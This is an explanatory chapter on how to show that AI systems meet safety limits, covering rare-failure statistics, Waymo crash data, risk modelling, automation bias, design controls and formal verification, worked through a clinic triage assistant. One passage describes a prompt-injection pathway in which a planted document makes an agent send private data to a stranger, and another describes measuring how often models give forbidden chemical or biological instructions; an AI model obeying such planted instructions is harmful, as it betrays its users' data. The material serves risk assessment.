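A zero-miss test can reject a system that meets the limit. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.3% meets the limit, but its chance of handling 750 urgent messages without a miss is 0.997⁷⁵⁰, or about 10.5%, so it would fail about nine times in ten. If it were rejected, the clinics would continue sorting by hand and could expect 2.5 serious harms a year, compared with 0.75 with the assistant.

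The developer can make the test fairer by allowing a few misses in a larger sample. In each row below, an assistant whose true miss rate is exactly 0.4% has a 5% chance of passing.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Messages of all kinds | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.3% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 150,000 | 11% | 47% |
| 2 | 1,575 | 315,000 | 15% | 79% |
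| 5 | 2,630 | 526,000 | 20% | 95% |
| 20 | 7,270 | 1,454,000 | 40% | Over 99% |

If an assistant is four times better than required, the developer can show that it meets the limit with about six months of messages. The 0.3% assistant is only slightly better than required, so the developer would need about 22,500 urgent messages to give it an 80% chance of passing. The clinics would take four and a half years to receive that many. In practice, a developer has to build a system that is much safer than the limit to show that it meets the limit.

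The developer must choose the row before testing. Otherwise it could start with the first row and move down a row after each miss until the assistant passed. Submitting one version after another causes the same problem. If 14 versions all had a miss rate of exactly 0.4%, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be slightly above 50%.

### Rates too low to test

Long before anyone applied this arithmetic to AI, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software failure rates like aviation's limit of one per billion flight hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this limit would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years to complete that test.

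In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly showed that someone who starts with no view about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again. A year without an accident is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years unless the engineers have other grounds for confidence, such as how they designed the program.

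Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the argument to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was no worse, a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take billions of miles.

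#### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now driven nearly that far. It has published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven up to the end of June 2026. That may still not be enough to show that its cars meet the European Commission's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, which would take 30 million hours without a death. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's cars had driven for about 13.5 million hours, which would be less than half the time needed even if no crash involving them had killed anyone.

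Risk can be estimated more precisely for events that happen more often. Waymo reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Those figures imply about 1,025 expected crashes and 185 actual ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. For crashes causing serious injury or worse, the company reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. Because there were so few of these crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

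A small sample can mislead. Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its driverless cars covered in Atlanta. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* reports that the driverless cars had none, but human drivers with an average of 1.2 such crashes would also have none about 30% of the time. The 86% reduction in all injury crashes in Atlanta is much better evidence, and Waymo describes it as statistically significant.

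The size of the benefit depends on what researchers count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

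TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Most of the other analyses came from Waymo or its partners, so it is important that independent researchers also found a large reduction.

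The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is strong for the places where they drive. Analysts have pointed out that these are urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Fewer injuries probably also mean fewer deaths, but the figures don't show how many fewer. A driverless car could avoid thousands of minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

It is much easier to show that a system is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It could be rejected without 275 million miles of driving because it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and had only six of the 14 driving skills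 they tested.

#### Getting by with less driving

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, describes several ways to show that a vehicle meets a limit with less driving. Manufacturers can measure a more common outcome than deaths, such as injuries or collisions. They can also simulate many versions of each traffic situation and weight the results by how often that situation occurs. Simulated hours are easy to produce, but an accurate estimate requires a complete list of situations and correct weights. If the manufacturer believes that people cross mid-block once in 100,000 miles and they actually do so once in 1,000, the estimated risk from that situation will be 100 times too low.

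Another approach is to split a low failure rate into higher ones that are easier to test. Suppose a second program rereads every message the assistant marks as routine. If the assistant misses at most 4% of urgent messages and the second program overlooks at most 10% of those, together they miss at most 0.4%. Testing each part separately takes only 75 urgent messages for the assistant and 30 missed ones for the second program, instead of 750. (The combined confidence would be nearer 90% than 95%, since either result could be wrong.)

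The saving is real only if the developer tests the second program on messages that the assistant missed. The second program might overlook 10% of ordinary urgent messages, but both programs could have trouble with a symptom in the last line. If the second program overlooked 60% of the messages that the assistant missed, the pair would miss 2.4% of urgent messages, six times the limit. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore require the faults to be independent to some degree for this approach. Butler and Finelli had already warned that no practical experiment can confirm independence at very low failure rates.

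### Harms that have not happened yet

None of these methods works for a harm with no record. Nuclear engineers can't wait for meltdowns to learn how often they occur, so they use *probabilistic risk assessment*. They map the sequences of events that could lead to a meltdown and combine the known failure rates of the parts involved.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the method doesn't carry over directly to AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers with failure rates that engineers know or can model, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

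Assessors still map the pathways to harm but give up most of the precision in estimating risk. They start from something the system can do and trace how it might lead to harm, or start from a harm and work back to what would make it possible. In one example, an attacker plants a document containing misleading data or hidden instructions among the files an AI agent consults. The agent later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to a stranger. For each pathway, the assessors choose a level of severity and a broad band of likelihood, and record the evidence and assumptions behind both.

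Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for the likelihood:

probability of the harmful scenario = probability that the capability exists × probability of misuse if it exists × probability of harm if someone misuses it

Broad bands reflect assessors' uncertainty better than exact figures do, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the bands are multiplied. Suppose assessors place the first probability between 10% and 100%, the second between 1% and 10%, and the third between 0.1% and 1%. The product could then be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. A developer could use such an estimate to decide which of two very different risks to study first, but not to show that a risk is below one in 10,000.

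Wisakanto and colleagues accept this trade-off. They cover many pathways roughly instead of a few in depth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That seems right at an early stage, when overlooking a whole category of harm would be worse than misjudging one probability.

### Putting numbers on scenarios

Murray and colleagues analyse fewer scenarios in more detail. For an attack, they use the factors in Anterola and colleagues' formula for marginal risk, but split the number of attempts into how many people would attack and how often each would try.

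They also divide success into steps, each conditional on the one before. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. At 90% per step, the result would be 59%, so small errors in the estimate for each step can add up to a large error in the total. Using more steps makes each question easier for an expert to answer, but it can leave out routes to success that the expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

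No one has enough data on AI-assisted attacks to fill in these factors, so most of the numbers come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates must rely heavily on it because some of the risks are unprecedented. Murray and colleagues ask experts questions such as how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if it had a model that could solve a given test problem but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence level. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The researchers repeat the question for harder problems to get a curve that links a model's test score to the probability of success.

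*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that the best AI models of the time increased the expected damage in seven of them. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from a larger number of attacks, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or did more damage.

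The experts' answers show how unreliable such numbers are. The researchers approached 43 specialists, but only nine took part, and they worked on only one of the nine scenarios. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer however capable the model was supposed to be. Some experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong, but others were about as confident as those in the middle. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

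They used language models as simulated experts to produce estimates for the other scenarios. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. A company that replaced its experts with a model might therefore report less risk without having made its system any safer.

The method is still useful for finding which factor matters most and where experts disagree. The researchers tested one expert reviewer by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities he was checking, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers can catch gross errors for well-known kinds of attack, but they may not catch them for loss of control over an AI system, where they have no past cases to compare the numbers with.

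### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can also learn about rare failures by measuring how likely each test message is to cause one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model can answer the same message differently each time. It may refuse a dangerous request in most of its answers but give the forbidden information in one in 1,000. They call the fraction of answers that contain the forbidden information the request's *elicitation probability*.

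Small probabilities matter when there are many messages. If 100,000 messages each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Some messages are also much riskier than others, and a larger sample will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the worst probability tends to rise in a regular way. They convert each probability *p* into a score and fit a straight line:

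score = −ln(−ln *p*)

score of the worst message among *n* ≈ *a* + *b* × ln *n*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten riskiest messages in the test, then extend the line to the number of messages expected in use. Suppose the worst of 100 urgent messages makes the assistant fail in 1% of attempts, and the worst of 1,000 in 5%. The line predicts 14% for the worst of 10,000 and 28% for the worst of 100,000. The developer would then know to look for messages this risky before a patient sends one.

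The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. This is good for something that hadn't appeared in the test, but a factor of ten is a large error when the aim is to show that a limit is met. A forecast of one in 1,000 would count as accurate even if the true probability were one in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

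The method also works only if failures become more likely gradually. If the clinics' software cuts off every message after 5,000 characters, short messages will not reveal the problem, and the line cannot predict it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as in the original sample. They also assumed that people would keep sending the same kinds of requests, which attackers who learn from their failures would not do. The rule of three makes no assumption about how the risk varies between messages, so it remains the safer basis for claiming that a limit is met, while the forecasts are better for deciding where to look for failures.

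### Risk matrices and false precision

Many organisations avoid these calculations by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models accepts a matrix as one way to express a risk, and gives "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" as an example.

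A risk matrix is quick to fill in, and people with different training can discuss it. It also suits harms that are hard to count, such as an invasion of privacy. But each cell covers a wide range of risks. Suppose a company treats a yearly probability above 10% as high, and more than 100 injuries as severe. An event with an 11% chance of injuring 110 people exceeds both thresholds and is coloured red. An event with a 9% chance of injuring 1,000 people falls below the probability threshold and gets a milder colour, although it would injure over seven times as many people on average.

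Matrices are also easy to manipulate. If the clinics marked any hazard causing less than one serious harm a year as green, the developer could list ten kinds of missed message separately, each causing half a serious harm a year. All ten would be green, even though together they caused five serious harms a year. A matrix therefore can't replace a limit on total harm.

Numerical scores, by contrast, can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare unrelated risks, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, citing work by Cox (2008) and by Aven and Reniers (2013). "Five serious harms a year" sounds like a measurement. The clinics can better judge how far to trust the estimate if it is given as "probably between two and 12, if the records are typical". Murray and colleagues reply that numbers at least allow others to show that an estimate was wrong.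 If a company predicts that its model will increase cybercrime tenfold and nothing changes, the error is clear, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is harder to prove wrong.

That is a good reason to prefer numbers with ranges wherever the developer has data. Where it has none, the method of Wisakanto and colleagues is a reasonable compromise. They still use a ten-level matrix, but they define each likelihood band by stated odds, so two assessors who choose the same band at least mean the same odds.

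### When the conditions or the model change

Every estimate describes a particular system, used on particular people at a particular time. The best-known estimate that did not hold elsewhere is for the sepsis model sold by Epic, an American supplier of hospital records software. Epic developed the model on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

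They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but at Michigan the figure was 63%. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have greatly underestimated how many patients the model missed and how many unnecessary alerts it raised.

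The study evaluated an old product, so it doesn't show what medical AI can do now. In 2022, STAT, a health news site, reported that Epic had overhauled the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study from Michigan, found that the original version did no better than chance when only predictions made before doctors had begun to suspect and treat sepsis were counted. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from data that reflected what the doctors were already doing. The study used data from 2018 to 2020, so the result doesn't apply to the revised model.

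The clinics could make the same mistake with their assistant. If its developer had tested it at other clinics, where patients write longer messages or nurses phone back sooner, the miss rate and the one-in-20 figure might not apply. An assistant that judged urgency partly by how quickly a nurse had replied would do well on old records but badly on new messages, because no nurse has replied to them yet.

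Updates cause a similar problem even if nothing changes at the clinics. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant every month. The clinics receive about 83,000 messages a month, of which about 417 are urgent. If the new version missed none of them, the developer could conclude from the rule of three only that its miss rate was below about 0.7%. By the time the clinics had collected 750 urgent messages, the developer would have replaced the version it was testing.

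Adding up the results of successive versions would provide enough messages but could hide a bad version. If nine versions each missed 0.2% of urgent messages and the tenth missed 2%, the average would be 0.38%, just within the limit, even though the version patients were using missed five times as many as the limit allows. A milder form of this concern applies to Waymo's total, which combines miles from a service that has kept changing. Between two recent analyses, the company added airport trips and moved into what it called more complex environments. It found that safety had held up, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from the total how the newest software would perform over 270 million miles.

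A manufacturer can partly solve this by running the current software in simulation on all its old driving records, another method that Ciuffo and colleagues describe. The clinics' developer could similarly keep a set of 750 urgent messages, never use them for training, and test every new version on them. It would have to replace some of the messages regularly, because patients' language changes and because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score gradually fits the assistant to those particular messages.

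The developer can also leave room for error. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. For the clinics, the developer might aim for a miss rate of 0.2% when the limit is 0.4%. Showing that the assistant meets this target would take 1,500 urgent messages without a miss. That is almost four months of the clinics' traffic, and the developer would have to leave the assistant unchanged throughout.

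## Reducing risk through design

An assistant that misses 2% of urgent messages causes five serious harms a year, and the clinics have set a limit of one. The developer could take some decisions away from the assistant, have a nurse check its work, or add a warning to the manual telling staff to be careful. The warning in the manual would cost the least but would probably prevent the fewest harms.

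### The order of the measures

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers to (a) eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, (b) add controls, where appropriate, for risks they cannot eliminate, and (c) give the organisation using the system information and, where appropriate, training.

VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers, finds no order of priority in Article 9's list, but says the new draft European standard, *AI Risk Management*, supplies one: inherently safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The Act's wording partly supports this reading. Step (b) covers only risks that design can't eliminate, so it has to follow (a), but nothing in (c) makes information a last resort. A provider who wrote a warning instead of adding a workable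 control would clearly be ignoring the standard's order, but it is less clear that they would be breaking the Act. The standard has a clause on this hierarchy, with further provisions on verifying each measure and evaluating the risk that remains.

The order matters because the three kinds of measure depend on people to different degrees. If the assistant has no command for deleting messages, it can't delete one, however tired the nurse is. A nurse's check of the assistant's work only helps if the nurse is paying attention. A warning also has to reach the right person, who must remember it and have time to act on it. If the manual told nurses to search the routine queue every evening for missed emergencies, they would be most likely to skip this on the busiest days, when there were the most messages to search.

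Developers have reasons to reverse the order. A warning costs almost nothing, doesn't delay the release and seems to move the blame to the user. Human review can also amount to no more than a warning. If the manual makes nurses responsible for every sorting decision, but the clinics bought the assistant to spare them that work, nobody has time to check its decisions. Before the Tempe crash, Uber similarly relied on its operators to deal with people crossing mid-block.

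Warnings are still necessary for any remaining risk. Article 9(5) requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of users. A receptionist may not know what "98% sensitivity" means, but will understand that about one urgent message in 50 ends up in the routine queue.

### Narrowing the task and limiting permissions

The surest way to prevent the assistant from making a mistake is to remove the decision from it. The clinics already do this for messages about children, which nurses sort by hand. They could also replace free-text prescription requests with a form that lists the patient's medicines and includes a question about new symptoms, so that the assistant would no longer have to detect a symptom, such as a numb arm, mentioned in the last line of a request. A patient who ticked "yes" would see advice on when to call an ambulance, and a nurse would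 get the message.

Narrowing what the assistant handles moves some of the risk elsewhere. Patients who find the form tiresome may phone instead, and they will still need the same nurses. Others will tick "no" out of habit. A developer who kept excluding difficult cases would also end up with an assistant that sorted only the easy messages.

Limiting permissions restricts what the system can do without changing its task. In the hazard analysis, an urgent alert could disappear when a patient with chest pain wrote again to say she felt better. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant move messages into the urgent queue but allowing only nurses to remove them. The assistant might still misunderstand the second message, but the misunderstanding would do no harm. The queue would be longer, however, because nurses would have to close every false alarm themselves.

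*Statement 11*, the Australian government's guidance, also applies the need-to-know principle to information. For the clinics, this could mean a contractor's access expires automatically when the repair is finished.

Permission limits fail if the software that enforces them has a gap. They also do little to prevent harm from inaction, because an assistant can leave an urgent message in the routine queue without exceeding any permission.

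Making actions reversible helps with some of the remaining errors. If the software keeps every original message and a record of each move, a nurse can undo a wrong label in seconds. But correcting the label can't undo the harm to a stroke patient who waited all weekend because of it. Developers should therefore estimate how long an error can go uncorrected before the harm becomes permanent, and make sure that somebody would notice it before then.

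### Falling back to a safe state

A *fail-safe* system moves to a less dangerous condition when something goes wrong. It can interrupt its own operation, as *Recital 75* suggests. The options in *Statement 11* include transferring control to a person and disengaging safely. For example, a railway signal can turn red when it loses power. For the clinics, the safe state is hand sorting, so every message should go to a nurse if the assistant stops working.

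The system first has to detect the failure. A crashed server is easy to notice, but an assistant that has started labelling every message routine is harder to spot because the urgent queue just looks quiet. Every ten minutes, the software could send the assistant a test message describing an emergency. If the message didn't reach the urgent queue within a minute, the software would switch to hand sorting and alert the staff. This would catch a general breakdown, but not a failure limited to certain messages, such as those with photographs.

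The safe state, in which nurses sort messages without the assistant, also has to remain safe over time. The clinics receive about 2,700 messages a day. After two years with the assistant, they may have fewer nurses on duty and some who have never sorted messages by hand. Switching off the assistant on a Monday morning could then delay every emergency in the queue. A fallback that depends on people needs regular practice and spare staff, both of which look wasteful when the fallback isn't needed.

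A system can also hand control to a person too late, as happened in the Tempe crash. A nurse has more time than a driver, but an alert that the assistant "may be unreliable," with no further detail, would leave her with hundreds of messages and no way to tell which to check first.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar messages

Under *abstention*, the assistant passes a message it is uncertain about to a nurse. A whole-system fallback would be too drastic a response to a single message. The developer needs a measure of uncertainty and a threshold above which the assistant abstains. A lower threshold catches more errors but creates more work for nurses.

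To decide when the system should abstain, the developer can measure how far a message differs from the training examples, which suits cases such as an unknown language or an unreadable photograph. The developer can also use the probability the model assigns to its own answer, or run the same message several times and have the system abstain if the answers differ.

All three can miss problems. A parent's message about a feverish baby may not look unusual when compared with the training examples. A model's own probabilities can also be badly wrong, as in Burton and colleagues' example of the pedestrian and the road sign.

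Repetition exposes only errors that vary between runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, such errors accounted for about half of the models' shortfall in consistency, though the questions were not medical. If an assistant labelled "can't feel my left arm" as routine on every run, repetition would not reveal the error, and no nurse would see the message.

The developer should therefore judge abstention by the errors it catches, not by how often the assistant abstains. If the assistant passed a random 2% of messages to nurses, the nurses would find about 2% of its misses. Any benefit beyond that comes from the assistant being more uncertain about the messages it would get wrong. An assistant that abstained often could look cautious but still be confident about most of its mistakes.

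### Independent rule-based checks

The developer can catch some confident errors with a second program that doesn't learn. It searches each message for phrases such as "chest pain", "can't breathe" or "numb arm", and sends any message containing one to a nurse, whatever the assistant decided. A doctor can check the whole list for mistakes, and the program always gives the same result for the same message.

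Rules that match phrases handle context and varied wording poorly. "No chest pain since the operation" would trigger an alert, while "my arm has gone to sleep and won't wake up" might not. Adding phrases catches more emergencies but also flags more routine messages, such as prescription requests. Patients may also learn to use the words that get a quick answer.

The check is independent only if it can succeed where the assistant fails. If the messaging software cuts off long texts before either program receives them, both will miss a symptom in the last line, so the developer should run the list on the patient's original message. Even then, both programs will fail on some messages, such as one in which autocorrect has changed the name of a heart drug.

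### Human review

Many developers rely on a person to catch what the software misses. But nurses probably find some of the same messages difficult as the assistant does, and its label probably influences their judgment. If the assistant misses 2% of urgent messages and nurses miss 1%, the two together will therefore probably miss more than the 0.02%, or one message a year, that multiplying the rates gives.

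An experiment close to the clinics' situation had much worse results. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates reports that they submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

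Automation bias affects specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
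|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and they were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures don't apply to a real product. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, though, because the reader would have had more time to get used to agreeing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

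Other studies give less reason to worry about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, a computer could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the doctors had evidently not just copied its assessments. But this doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

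Adding a doctor doesn't necessarily improve on the AI's performance, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks but took longer, and showed no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial likewise found that AI advice improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors with that advice did not clearly outperform the AI alone. People may still be useful for cases the AI has never encountered, but a developer has to measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

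#### Making review work

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies how language models defer to security software, draws on earlier research with people to distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of *commission*, someone follows bad advice. In an error of *omission*, they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The experiments with drafts and mammograms mainly tested whether people accept something wrong that they are shown. The clinics' worst hazard is an omission, since a nurse who works through the urgent queue never sees an urgent message that was left out of it. Review can prevent this only if she also receives the right messages from outside that queue.

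How the software presents a message also affects risk. People rely less on a machine if they decide before seeing its answer, so the clinics could, at no extra cost, hide the assistant's guess on an uncertain message until the nurse has sorted it herself. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the answer easy to check. Highlighting "numb since lunch" would let a nurse check an urgent label at a glance, while a long paragraph justifying a routine label might make the label more convincing without making it easier to check.

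Correcting the machine should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort. If a nurse had to fill in a form to move a message to the urgent queue, some urgent messages would stay in the wrong queue.

Reviewing AI output carefully takes time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study of 10,679 replies to patients, in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often missed the clinical context and could add to doctors' work. Sorting a message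 is quicker than answering one, but the clinics should be suspicious of any plan in which nurses check everything and still save as much time as before.

### Formal verification

For some kinds of software, developers can go beyond tests and reviewers by using *formal verification*. They write a property as a mathematical statement, such as "this program never reads memory it doesn't own", and prove that the program satisfies it. A proof checker then verifies every step. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, the proof covers every input the statement applies to, so developers don't have to estimate a failure rate for that property.

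Formal software verification used to require years of expert work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The team started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test's expected outcome into a property of the compiled program. Claude wrote proofs of these properties, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points (the places where the tests feed in data), no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory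 error or a failed assertion. The work took a few weeks.

This is the strongest assurance any of these measures can give, but it has precise limits. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a library for calculating drug doses that never crashes could pass every proof and still return twice the correct dose.

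#### What the proof leaves out

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, points out that you can't verify a property without first specifying it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the stated property is what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that carries out formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their examples are persuasive. In one, an AI tool had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool restricted *x* to whole numbers without flagging the change. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition could never hold and the false claim became provable.

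In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often a "verified" label means little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce another team's method for generating verified programs. On one set of simple coding problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted didn't state what the result should be. For these programs, the verifier could check properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its result was correct. The statements were missing partly because the original method's example prompt didn't ask for them, so the figure is a criticism of the "verified" label more than of the model.

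Vempaty and colleagues then used their own method, which ties every program to a written specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

People make these mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

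The clinics' developer could use formal verification for the ordinary software around the assistant. One useful property would be:

for every message *m*: if *m* contains a phrase on the symptom list, *m* enters the urgent queue and stays there until a nurse opens it

If the model of the software was accurate, a proof would rule out cut-off texts, lost alerts and reassuring second messages as causes of a missed phrase. The developer can't prove that "every urgent message reaches a nurse", because nobody can define "urgent" in terms of the characters a patient types, which is why the clinics need a system that learns. This is another example of the semantic gap. Even with a proof that the software follows the list of phrases, doctors still have to decide which phrases belong on it.

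### Redesigning the clinics' assistant

The developer can now apply the order to the assistant that misses 2%. All the figures are invented.

Reducing risk through design starts with changes that don't depend on anyone's attention. The assistant no longer has permission to remove messages from the urgent queue, and the software passes on every message in full. These changes remove two entries from the hazard log, but suppose that the 100 urgent messages the assistant misses each year are all ones it misunderstands. Neither change would prevent those misses.

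The developer then adds two protective controls. The first sends every message that mentions a symptom on a fixed list to a nurse, which catches 60 of the 100 urgent messages the assistant missed. The second sends messages the assistant classified with low confidence to a nurse, who reviews them without seeing the assistant's classification. This covers 30 of the remaining 40 urgent messages, and nurses recognise 25 of them. The controls still miss 15 urgent messages, five that nurses misjudged and ten that the assistant classified with high confidence.

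| Version | Urgent messages missed per year | Miss rate | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 100 | 2% | 5 |
| With the symptom list | 40 | 0.8% | 2 |
| With the list and nurse review | 15 | 0.3% | 0.75 |

The redesigned system meets the limit of one serious harm a year, whereas hand sorting causes 2.5. Its rate is so close to the limit that proving it complies would take several years of messages.

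The last measure is information for patients. Before they send a message, the software tells them which symptoms need an ambulance. The developer counts no reduction in harm from this notice, because many patients won't read it. But it is the only one of these measures that can help someone whose message doesn't mention the dangerous symptom.

#### The cost of the extra work

Suppose the list sends nurses 10,000 routine messages a year by mistake, and the assistant is unsure about another 20,000 messages. Nurses have to read about 82 extra messages a day. At two minutes each and €45 an hour, the cost is:

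30,000 × 2 minutes = 1,000 hours; 1,000 × €45 = €45,000 a year

The two controls prevent 4.25 serious harms a year, at a cost of about €10,600 per harm prevented. The clinics valued preventing one at €500,000, so the spending is easy to justify.

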